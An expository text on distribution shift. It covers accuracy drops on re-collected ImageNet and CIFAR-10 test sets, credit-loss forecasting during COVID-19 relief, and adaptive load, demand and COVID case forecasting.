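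| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

By Recht and colleagues' reckoning, the loss on ImageNet was equal to about five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. ResNet-152 was 21st on the old ImageNet images and 21st on the new ones, and AlexNet stayed 64th. A straight line predicted each model's new accuracy well from its old one (both in per cent):

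CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

The old scores could therefore be used to choose between two classifiers, but they understated how often a classifier would be wrong. ResNet-110's error rate more than doubled, from 6.5% on the original CIFAR-10 test set to 14.8% on the re-collected one.

Cross-validation on the original CIFAR-10 data would not have predicted the drop. One network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on every reshuffled split of that data, but 84.9% on the new images. About 8% of the old test images were near-copies of training images, which explained less than one percentage point of the drop. Retuning a model's settings for the new images recovered half a point, and adding half of the new images to the training data also made little difference.

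They also trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones, and the best was right only 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Networks could identify the hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly, but here, with only 3,200 training images, comparing the inputs did not reveal a difference. Nine graduate students also labelled the images that models most often got wrong, and on average they did no worse on the new ones.

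### Evidence against overfitting to the test set

On CIFAR-10, models that scored four points higher on the old test scored almost seven points higher on the new one. If later models had improved by fitting quirks of the old test images, those same models might have scored only one or two points higher on the new test, and the line relating new accuracy to old accuracy would have had a slope below 1. The newest models also lost the least accuracy, even though they had the most opportunity to overfit.

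The slope of 1.69 exaggerates how robust the best models were. A model that starts at 98% accuracy makes few errors, so its accuracy can fall by fewer points than a weaker model's while its error rate rises by a larger factor. In the 2018 study, the error rate tripled for some of the best models and roughly doubled for simpler ones.

Recht and colleagues suggest a model that allows for this. Suppose each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, and under their assumptions about how skill and difficulty combine,

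accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier. The results roughly fit this pattern: for the seven CIFAR-10 models in the researchers' summary, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by 0.42 to 0.47, even though the drops in accuracy range from 2.9 to 12.5 points. The slope on this scale is therefore close to 1. That is weaker evidence of real progress than the slope of 1.69 appears to be, but it still shows no sign that later progress was illusory.

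This test would miss overfitting if reuse had inflated every model's score equally, because the slope would not change. Only a hidden test set from the original collection could detect it. It is also unclear why so much reuse did so little harm. The researchers suggest that the field's habits may limit how much information about the test set leaks into new models, or that standard training methods may produce models too similar for selection among them to matter much. Their data do not favour either explanation.

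### Selection frequency and difficulty

To see how much their choice of images mattered, Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidates. One used only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other used the ten most frequently selected images in each class.

| Rule for choosing new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
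|---|---|---|
| Match the old images (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets came from Flickr, and the researchers had checked the labels in each. Yet average accuracy was 14 points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. A model's ImageNet accuracy therefore correctly measures its performance on images that passed one team's filter, but it was never an estimate of how well the model recognises objects in Flickr photographs generally.

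The result in the first row is puzzling because ImageNetV2 should have been slightly easier than the original, whose images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment.

### Statistical bias in the matching

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching step. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it. The researchers who re-collected the images estimated this frequency from about ten workers per image, so their estimates were noisy. Each estimate was as likely to be too high as too low, but matching on them still introduced bias because the old and new images came from different pools.

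Suppose every image is either clear, so that 90% of workers would select it, or doubtful, so that 50% would. Suppose also that 90% of the old images are clear, because the ImageNet team had already filtered them, but only 30% of the unfiltered Flickr candidates are. About 6% of clear images and 12% of doubtful ones would get exactly seven selections from ten workers. By Bayes' rule, an old image with this score has an 82% chance of being clear, and a Flickr candidate has a 17% chance. Matching images at this score would therefore replace mostly clear images with mostly doubtful ones.

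More workers reduce the bias but never remove it. In a simple model where true selection frequencies follow beta distributions with parameters α and β for Flickr and α + 1 and β for ImageNet, matching with n workers per image gives a new dataset whose true frequencies are a mixture:

n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr distribution

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the mixture is the unfiltered Flickr distribution.

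The matched dataset's average of 0.73 could not reveal the problem, because the researchers calculated it from the same scores they had used to choose the images. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that landed heads every time. The coins look two-headed based on those flips, and only flipping them again can show that they aren't.

They therefore collected new judgments from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new images were less recognisable after all. Both figures were higher than in the first experiment, probably because the second team screened its workers more strictly. The stricter screening cannot explain the whole result, because the bias also appeared in the original data. When the team repeated the matching with judgments from five workers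 instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as the noise explanation predicts.

Finally, they estimated how accurate the models would be if ImageNetV2 had the same true selection frequencies as the old images. Reweighting the new images with the 40-worker scores reduced the average drop across their models from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those scores were still noisy, so they applied two corrections. The jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, gave a drop of 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By this last estimate, the accidental choice of harder images caused about 70% of the original drop.

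The exact share depends on modelling assumptions, but all three methods remove at least half of the drop. Recht and colleagues had already concluded that the new images were slightly harder, so this finding mainly explains how they became harder. They had also claimed that newer models are more robust, but the correction lowers the ImageNet slope from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, which removes the apparent gain. With the lower slope, a small amount of overfitting is also harder to rule out.

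The selection process may also account for part of the remaining 3.6 points. Workers approved the old images when ImageNet was built and rated them well again years later, whereas the new images had to pass only once. The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10, where the researchers did not match images by selection frequency.

### Errors and habits in the labels

ImageNetV2 was labelled using the same procedure as ImageNet, so it could not show whether models had adapted to that procedure. ImageNet's builders had searched for pictures of one class at a time and asked workers only whether that class was present. A photograph of a desk with a monitor and keyboard could therefore have any of several correct labels, depending on which search had found it.

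In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the validation images. They collected candidate labels from a varied group of models. If the models and the old label did not all agree on an image, they showed workers its candidate labels, up to eight at once. A prediction counted as correct if it matched any label that the workers' answers supported. Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 extra points on the new ones among the weaker half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

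These diminishing returns had not appeared on ImageNetV2. Images labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, so a model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the old label about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time. They had evidently learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. Beyer and colleagues call this overfitting to the labelling procedure, but it need not result from reusing the test set, since models could learn the same patterns from the training labels.

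More recent work suggests that label problems also contributed to the drop on ImageNetV2. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to ImageNetV2 having more images with several valid labels, for which a model can give a correct answer and still be marked wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) examined images for which two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. Among these images, the shared answer conflicted with carefully corrected labels for 4.74% of the original ImageNet images and with the existing labels for 11.15% of the ImageNetV2 images. They infer that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong.

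That inference assumes the two models make the same mistake equally often on both sets, which is doubtful if the ImageNetV2 images are harder. These explanations also overlap with selection frequency, because workers are probably less likely to select a cluttered or mislabelled image. The shares of the drop attributed to each factor therefore cannot be added together.

Volkov and colleagues also had trained annotators relabel all 50,000 original validation images with the help of AI models. About 12% of the old labels were wrong, and a third of the images showed objects from more than one class. With the corrected labels, the measured accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, rose from 91.3% to 91.4%. But on single-class images whose original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the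 time and EVA-02 36%. Training on ImageNet probably teaches a model some of the dataset's mistakes.

The corrected labels also changed the ranking of the ten models. EfficientNetV2 fell from third to fifth, and DINOv3 fell from fifth to seventh. The differences between these models are small, but new labels seem to have changed the rankings more than new images did.

### Models on one line, and the exceptions

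The straight-line relationship between old and new accuracy is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared 219 ImageNet models on the old images and on ImageNetV2, and found an R² of 0.996 on the Φ⁻¹ scale. For models that classify satellite images, trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018, R² was 0.984. Changing a model's settings or training it for longer usually moved it along the line.

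Some models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy on the new images than other models with the same original score, but they still lost some. The usual drop therefore seems to come partly from training on the original distribution and partly from the new images being harder.

Language models show a similar pattern. Miller and colleagues cite a rebuilt version of SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Models' scores on the old and new versions were almost perfectly correlated. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes that language models that do better on familiar kinds of data are also likely to do better on unfamiliar kinds.

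The exceptions can be severe. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, the new images come from a hospital not represented in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. This range would be expected if only some of the models had relied on hospital-specific cues. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with added random noise was also only weakly related to accuracy on the original images, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

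Miller and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, plotting models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on the original data gives a line when the data shift in a random direction unrelated to the models. The line can disappear if the shift targets features that particular models rely on. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on the original data do worse on new data.

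A linear trend across a whole dataset can also hide failures within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found groups of images in widely used benchmarks for which the usual relationship breaks down. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers trained thousands of models and looked for new examples that the best models got wrong. They separated these from examples that are hard to classify. The images in each group had something recognisable in common, which matters because a search through enough subsets will turn up a few reversals by chance.

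*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that benchmarks show this line because they leave out the shifts that make shortcuts harmful. ImageNetV2's makers deliberately kept the source and collection method the same as ImageNet's, so a shortcut that worked on the old images would probably work on the new ones too. Its stable rankings are therefore weak evidence that the best model at one hospital will also be the best at another with different scanners.

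## Credit models when pandemic relief separated job loss from default

During the COVID-19 pandemic, forecasts of how many borrowers would default were badly wrong, but scores that rank borrowers by risk seem to have kept working fairly well. The forecasts failed mainly because governments supported people who had lost their jobs and let many borrowers postpone payments. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern on re-collected test sets, where they made more errors but kept almost the same ranking.

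### Loss forecasts and credit scores

A loss forecast estimates how much of its lending a bank will fail to collect. Canals-Cerdá (2026), in *Model Risk Under CECL*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, writes such a model as

y = ψ(s, m) + ε

where y is the future loss or default rate, s describes the loans, m describes the economy, and ε is unpredictable variation. The bank estimates ψ from past loans and then puts in a forecast of m, in which unemployment is usually the most important number. The level of the forecast matters because the bank sets money aside to match it.

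The Equifax Risk Score is meant to predict whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. Its formula is secret, but credit scores generally depend on a person's payment history, balances and length of credit history. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) notes that credit scores are designed only to rank borrowers, so they cannot forecast a rise in defaults across the economy.

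### The losses that did not arrive

US unemployment jumped from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.7% in April. Defaults had usually risen a few months after unemployment, and loss models had learned this pattern. In May, McKinsey's *COVID-19 crisis could almost triple US credit-card losses* (2020) gave a typical forecast. But charge-offs, loans banks write off as uncollectable, fell to record lows between 2020 and 2022.

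The reserves banks held for loan losses rose steeply in early 2020, but the increase doesn't measure model error alone. Most large banks had just adopted a new accounting standard, CECL, which requires them to reserve for all the losses they expect over a loan's life. The switch alone raised reserves by about 30% on average. Banks also adjusted their models' results by hand.

Relief kept defaults low. The government sent out stimulus cheques and extended unemployment benefits, and the CARES Act of March 2020 let people pause payments (forbearance) on government-backed mortgages and student loans. Many private lenders offered similar pauses. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2021), in *Government and Private Household Debt Relief*, counted more than 70 million consumers who entered forbearance by May 2021. These borrowers had loans worth $2.3 trillion and missed $86 billion of payments.

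*COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model* (deRitis, August 2020) attributed the error to an omitted variable. People stop paying when they lose income, and unemployment had been a good proxy for lost income. But relief raised many households' incomes while unemployment rose sharply. This was concept shift, because the same borrowers at the same unemployment rate now had a lower probability of default. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) found signs of something similar in Brazilian credit data. After February 2020, changes in the outcome and its relation to the inputs made up a larger share of the total shift, possibly because banks and credit bureaus were helping borrowers.

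### Where the error came from

A loss forecast can be wrong because the economic forecast was wrong or because the relation between the economy and defaults changed. Let m̂ be the forecast of the economy, ψ̂ the relation estimated from past data, and Φ(s, m, g) the true relation, which also depends on government relief g. Leaving out ε,

forecast error = [ψ̂(s, m̂) − ψ̂(s, m)] + [ψ̂(s, m) − Φ(s, m, g)]

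The first bracket comes from the economic forecast and the second from the model. Economic forecasts were poor. In the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional forecasters, the average one-year-ahead error for unemployment reached 9 percentage points, compared with a previous record of 4.

To separate the models' own errors from errors in economic forecasts, Canals-Cerdá gave his models the actual economic figures instead of forecasts. He used car loans from a 5% sample of Americans with credit records and sorted them into eight risk groups by credit score and loan size. For each group, the model used state unemployment and its recent change to predict defaults over nine quarters. When he trained it on loans made between 2001 and 2017, it predicted a surge in defaults during the pandemic that did not happen. A version without the unemployment inputs was much closer to actual defaults, so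 most of the error came from how the model used unemployment.

Leaving out unemployment does not work in every downturn, however. Canals-Cerdá also compared simple models of credit card losses at the 100 largest banks. The version with unemployment adjusted faster during the Great Recession of 2007–09, but the version without it did much better in the pandemic. A bank choosing between them in March 2020 would have needed to know how much relief was coming.

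Sengupta and Wheeler (2024), in *Credit card loss forecasting*, tried to fix the models without giving up economic inputs. They used monthly account records from the largest US card banks for 2008 to 2018 to build models of the kind these banks typically use, then applied them to 2019–21. They traced much of the error to two design choices. The models relied mainly on labour market indicators, and they responded to temporary swings in these as well as to lasting changes. Adding other measures of the economy and adjusting the inputs to capture only sustained changes significantly reduced the pandemic errors, with little loss of accuracy in earlier years, including the Great Recession.

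This fix is more appealing than ignoring the economy, but Sengupta and Wheeler chose both changes after seeing how the pandemic turned out. Discounting temporary swings worked because unemployment fell within months. In a recession that starts as suddenly but lasts for years, it could delay the warning.

### How relief changed credit scores

Relief affected credit scores by changing their inputs. Under the CARES Act, lenders generally reported paused loans to credit bureaus as current (up to date), even when borrowers paid nothing. Some borrowers' records improved as soon as their loans were paused. About 8% of the mortgages that entered forbearance by May 2020 were already delinquent, according to *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance?* (2021), from Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. Once in forbearance, most of these appeared as current in credit bureau records,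 in some cases without any payment, while reports to the investors who owned the mortgages still showed them as delinquent.

A companion post, Liberty Street Economics' *What’s Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021), reports the effect on credit scores. The table combines figures from the two posts for the year to March 2021.

| Mortgage borrowers | Took forbearance | Never took it |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in credit score | +14 points | +7 points |
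| Change in credit card balances | −23% | −15% |
| Delinquency rate on other debts, March 2021 | 5.8% | About 2% |

The New York Fed economists attributed the larger rise in credit scores among people in forbearance to missed payments that credit records treated as made, and warned that scores might become less informative for a while. The card balances suggest that part of the extra rise was genuine, because paying down cards also raises a score. But even as this group's average score improved, delinquency on its other debts (excluding student loans) rose by a percentage point over the year, while it stayed roughly flat for everyone else.

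Mortgage borrowers with scores below 620 gained an average of 57 points. Some of that gain would probably have happened anyway, since people with unusually low scores often recover. Zhang and Ding (2024), in *Consumer Credit Score Dynamics During the COVID-19 Pandemic and the Great Recession*, found that 14.6% of all consumers below 620 moved up to the next risk category in the first year of the Great Recession, compared with 22.9% in the first year of the pandemic.

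Forbearance explains much less of the rise in scores across the whole population, because too few households were in mortgage forbearance to move the average much. Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, found that the average household score rose from about 712 to 719 between March and September 2020, mainly because people were using less of their credit card limits. A fall of 10 percentage points in the share of the limit used went with a 9-point rise in score. By their rough calculation, lower card use explains about 30% of the second-quarter increase for the tenth of households with the lowest scores and 40–45% for the rest. But forbearance prevented a large drop in the scores of households that had stopped paying, so lenders had more reason to distrust the score of a borrower in forbearance than the average score.

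### Ranking under relief

If relief halved every borrower's odds of default, a loss forecast that ignored it would be about twice as high as actual losses, but the ranking of borrowers by risk would stay the same. Relief makes the ranking worse only if it helps some borrowers more than others. Relief was uneven to some extent, because defaults on car loans fell furthest below their earlier trend in the highest-risk groups. This narrows the differences between groups without necessarily changing their order.

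Canals-Cerdá's eight risk groups, based largely on the Equifax score, ranked car loans about as well as before. For loans made in each year from 2001 to 2020, the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84, with the lowest values in 2006–09 and 2020. This is fairly good evidence that scores remained useful, but the defaults come from the same kind of credit records that relief had altered, so a paused loan reported as current would not count as a default. Anyona and Poucin also conclude in *Credit Bureau scores in period of uncertainty* that credit bureau models remained highly predictive, though they work for a credit bureau.

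Mortgage data seem to contradict this. In *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, Kündig and Sigrist (2024) used five models to predict defaults on loans that the government-sponsored company Freddie Mac had bought or guaranteed. They predicted one year ahead for every year from 2008 to 2022. The AUROC stayed high during the 2008 financial crisis, dropped considerably for all five models in 2020, and then recovered. Kündig and Sigrist suggest that lockdowns caused defaults in a different way from ordinary recessions.

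How Freddie Mac's data record defaults may matter at least as much. Kündig and Sigrist counted a loan as defaulted once it was 90 days behind, and investors' records continued to show paused mortgages as delinquent. Their data show a one-year spike in defaults in 2020, while banks' charge-offs were falling. Many of the borrowers counted as defaulting were therefore probably using a payment pause that the law allowed. If so, the AUROC was lower partly because the models were poor at predicting who would take up forbearance, which they had never been trained to do.

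### What happened when relief ended

Banks worried that relief was only delaying losses. In March 2021, 2.9% of all mortgage borrowers were in forbearance and not paying. If all of them fell seriously behind when the programme ended, the serious delinquency rate would rise from 0.9% to about 3.8%, according to Liberty Street Economics. The rate before the pandemic was 1.3%. As late as August 2021, Haughwout, Lee and colleagues wrote that the effect of ending the programmes was unclear (*Forbearance Participation Declines as Programs’ End Nears*).

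No general wave of losses had appeared by the end of 2022, and Canals-Cerdá concludes that relief probably prevented more losses than banks had expected. High house prices also allowed struggling homeowners to sell and repay their loans, which many could not do after 2008.

The credit score at the 10th percentile rose from 535 in early 2020 to 561 in mid-2021, then fell to about 550 by the third quarter of 2023, according to Zhang and Ding. By then the higher scores had probably affected lending. Lenders raised card limits by an average of $8,193 for people who moved from the middle risk category to the top one between early 2020 and early 2023, compared with $5,269 for those who stayed in the middle.

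### Training on pandemic data

Developers then had to decide what to do with the data from 2020 and 2021. Breeden (2025) says in *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring* that most organisations either left these years out or included them without adjustment.

Training on pandemic data can produce new errors. Kündig and Sigrist refitted their models each year, and after the spike in 2020 they all predicted very high losses for 2021. The overestimates were worst in the models that let regional risk vary over time, because these carried the conditions of 2020 into 2021. Frequent refitting can make predictions worse after a shock that lasts one year, although it worked well for flu estimates.

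Leaving out the relief years also means losing earlier loans, because defaults take years to observe. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, Tan (2026) wanted to train mortgage models only on outcomes from before the relief and test them on loans made in 2020 and 2021. He had to exclude all loans made from 2017 to 2019 because their outcome periods overlapped with the relief. His method uses unemployment and house prices to adjust how a model summarises a borrower's payment history. On loans from the mortgage company Fannie Mae, this raised the AUROC by 0.015 to 0.021 in the 2007–09 crisis but by only about 0.005 in the pandemic. On Freddie Mac loans, the pandemic gain over the baseline was too small to distinguish from zero.

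Breeden's own method keeps the pandemic data but first removes the effect of the date:

log odds of default = F(age of loan) + H(date) + Σⱼ cⱼsⱼ

F describes how risk changes as a loan ages, and H describes how good or bad conditions were for borrowers in each month. Breeden estimates both from past defaults, so he doesn't need unemployment figures or a measure of relief. He then holds F and H fixed while fitting the weights cⱼ on borrower characteristics sⱼ, such as the credit score. The weights should therefore reflect differences between borrowers rather than the unusual conditions of 2020.

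In tests on Fannie Mae mortgages, the adjustment made little difference in normal periods. For 2020–21, it raised the Gini coefficient (2 × AUROC − 1) by about 0.28, a very large gain equivalent to about 0.14 in AUROC. Breeden, who works for a credit modelling company, attributes the gain to better training, because the adjustment separates the effects of borrowers' quality from those of pandemic conditions.

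That explanation doesn't fit all of his results, because models trained on data from 2016 and 2017 also gained, although they had never seen pandemic data. A more likely reason is that the tests supplied the actual value of H for each month. In a test that pools many months, this lets the model rank loans from bad months as riskier, much as Zech's pneumonia model gained from recognising the hospital. Calculating the AUROC separately for each month would show how much of the gain comes from ranking loans better within a month. A lender making a new loan also does not know future values of H.

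### What lenders could have known

There were warning signs before 2020. The data used to build loss models covered millions of loans but very few recessions. Canals-Cerdá's car loan data included two recessions before the pandemic, and the card records that Sengupta and Wheeler used began in the middle of one. The number of recessions matters more than the number of loans for learning how the economy affects defaults. Google's flu model had a similar limitation, with many data points but only four winters.

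The inputs also went far outside their past range. State unemployment rates were mostly between 3% and 7% in 2001–07 and between 6% and 12% in 2009–11, but they ranged from 2.2% to 28.5% in the first half of 2020. Banks could see this as soon as the April figures came out. When Canals-Cerdá trained his model only on loans from 2001 to 2005, it greatly underestimated defaults in the Great Recession. Any bank with similar records could have run the same test years before the pandemic and seen the danger.

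Anyone reading the list of inputs could also see that it had no variable for government policy. *Predicting Consumer Default* had reported in 2019 that the rank correlation between credit scores and actual defaults dropped during the Great Recession. The change in reporting was public once the CARES Act passed, and by May 2020 someone in a webinar run by the credit bureau Equifax had asked how long scores would be less predictive (*May 2020 Market Pulse Series*, Equifax).

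Nobody could have predicted the date of the pandemic or the size of the relief from past loan data. Adding a policy variable in 2019 would not have helped much, because there was no earlier programme of this kind to estimate its effect from. Governments also extended relief as conditions worsened, so higher unemployment brought more help, which weakened the usual link between unemployment and default (an example of what economists call the Lucas critique). A bank could have known in 2019 that its model was untested at 15% unemployment, but not whether the model would predict too many defaults or too few.

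## Forecasts of infections and demand during the pandemic

Banks had to wait months to learn how wrong their loss forecasts were. Electricity companies and grocery services found out within a day or so, and many of them regained most of their accuracy within weeks by updating their models. Forecasters of COVID-19 cases also had new data every week, but their forecasts kept failing whenever cases began to rise or fall quickly.

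### Demand models when routines stop

Grid operators must match production to consumption because they can store very little electricity. Their models predict the next day's load (total consumption) from the weather, the calendar and lagged values, such as the load a day or a week earlier. Lockdowns caused concept shift by closing shops and offices, so the load on a mild Tuesday in April was no longer the same as before.

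How long the resulting error lasts depends on how much weight a model gives to lagged values. A very simple model predicts today's load from yesterday's:

ŷₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁

Here c stands for everything the model has learned about ordinary days. If load normally stays near a level μ, a well-fitted model has c = (1 − φ)μ. If load then drops by D and stays there, the forecast from the second day on is μ − φD and the actual load is μ − D, so the forecast is too high by (1 − φ)D every day. With φ = 1, the error disappears after the first day, but with φ = 0.6, 40% of it remains until someone re-estimates the model. In normal times, though, a model that mostly repeats yesterday's load does badly because it misses changes in the weather.

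Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, measured these effects on national data. They work for EDF, the main French electricity provider, which forecasts mainly with generalized additive models (GAMs). A GAM adds up separate smooth curves for inputs such as temperature and time of year. They trained theirs on data from 2012 to August 2019, and the table shows its average percentage error in the months that followed.

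| Model | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past load only (ARIMA) | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| Fixed GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| GAM with continuous updating | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same, with a break at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| GAM that treats every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination of all forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

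The GAM had an error of 1.39% on more than six months of data it had not been trained on, so its track record was sound. Its error more than tripled during lockdown. The GAM used the load from the day and the week before, but it had also learned how load normally changes between particular days, such as the jump from Sunday to Monday. In lockdown every day resembled a Saturday, so the jump mostly disappeared and the model kept predicting too much load.

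Errors also grew on other grids, though by how much depends on the comparison. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) reports that some models' errors almost tripled in New York City. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) reports that the Californian operator's overestimates rose from 1.28% in April 2019 to 5.39% in April 2020, based on randomly selected days. But *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found that California's average error was smaller in 2020 than in 2019, an unusually bad year. The evidence is clearer for New York and Florida, where errors after the stay-at-home orders were larger than they had been a year earlier and larger than in January 2020.

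### Recovery through updating

The updated models in the French table use a Kalman filter, which treats the weights on a model's inputs as quantities that drift over time. After each new observation, it corrects the weights in proportion to the latest error:

new weights = old weights + gain × (actual load − predicted load)

A large gain lets the model adapt quickly but makes it overreact to random variation in normal times. Obst and colleagues therefore allowed much larger changes in the weights on the day lockdown began. By the second month, this version's error was 1.62%, close to its level before the pandemic, while the fixed GAM's was still 3.12%.

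Updating a model cannot help on the first day of a change, when there are no new data to learn from. For the early days of the lockdown, the researchers adjusted the French model using the changes seen in electricity consumption in Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. This reduced the model's typical error on the first two days from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. From mid-April, however, the adjusted model was much worse than the fixed GAM, because Italian consumption recovered faster than French consumption.

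A forecasting competition in early 2021 tested whether models could cope with the aftermath. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) describes the format: for 30 days, entrants predicted the next day's hourly load in an undisclosed place and then received the actual figures. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) reports the errors of the winning entry's component models. The table gives their mean absolute errors in megawatts; the average load was 1,100 megawatts. The fixed models used only data from before 2020, and the last column shows results for one of the most successful daily updating settings.

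| Model | Fixed, Jan–Feb 2020 | Fixed, Jan–Feb 2021 | Updated daily, Jan–Feb 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past load only | 27.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Linear regression | 19.9 | 22.8 | 11.2 |
| GAM | 19.3 | 22.7 | 12.4 |
| Neural network | 20.6 | 16.7 | 12.4 |

The model that used only past load was the worst before the pandemic but the best of the fixed models a year later, so anyone choosing a fixed model on its record in early 2020 would have rejected it. Daily updating reversed the order again, because the other models could then use the weather without relying on pre-pandemic patterns of demand.

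Updating worked well only when it gave old data less weight. The winners also retrained a random forest every day on all the data since 2017, and its error was 15.0 megawatts, no better than the fixed model of past load. Three years of ordinary days probably outweighed the recent ones. Another setting relearned the GAM's weights from March 2020 onwards and treated all later days equally. It had been among the best in France that spring, but in the competition it raised the GAM's error to 28.4 megawatts. De Vilmarest and Goude also kept changing their strategy in response to the latest results. Their error was 10.84 megawatts, and they later calculated that it would have been 10.51 without the changes.

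A model used in grocery delivery also became less accurate, though the evidence is less detailed. Instacart, an American delivery company, uses the model to predict whether a shop will have an item in stock. In mid-March 2020 shoppers began stockpiling, and the company's measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%, according to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020). Instacart switched from training on several weeks of data to using at most ten days, and recalculated its predictions every hour instead of every three. By June the measure was back to about 85%. Some of that recovery may have come from shops restocking their shelves, and nobody reported how the old model would have done by then.

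Fast updating can make long-range forecasts less accurate. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) tested year-ahead forecasts of French and German load. Forecasts made during the spring 2020 lockdowns assumed that load would stay low. It soon rebounded, so they were far too low for much of the following year. The same error led mortgage models to predict very high losses for 2021.

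### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths. By May 2022 it held forecasts from more than 90 teams and 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The hub also published an ensemble forecast, usually the median of all the submitted forecasts.

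Teams had to state how uncertain they were. For cases, they submitted a median m and three intervals meant to contain the true number 50%, 80% and 95% of the time. The main measure of accuracy was the weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better. With y as the true number, K as the number of intervals, lₖ and uₖ as the ends of interval k, and αₖ as its intended chance of missing,

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σₖ((αₖ/2)(uₖ − lₖ) + dₖ)] / (K + ½)

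where dₖ is the distance from y to the interval, or zero if y falls inside it. Suppose a team gives a 95% interval of 800 to 1,200 cases and the true number is 1,300. Within the sum, this interval contributes 0.025 × 400 + 100 = 110. An interval of 600 to 1,400 would have contributed only 20. Teams therefore lose a little for being vague and a lot for being confidently wrong.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 models of weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021 with a simple baseline. The baseline predicted that next week's number would equal this week's, with a range based on past weekly changes. Eighteen of the models beat it. The ensemble, which combined forecasts from multiple models, did best. Its error score was 39% lower than the baseline's, and its 95% intervals contained the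 true number 90% of the time.

The best single model was nearly as good, at 37% below the baseline. But the leading models changed from one phase of the pandemic to the next, so nobody could have reliably picked the best one in advance. The ensemble produced the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. Combining forecasts helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. This is also why adding the "Saturday" forecast, which was poor on its own, improved the French combination in the first month of lockdown.

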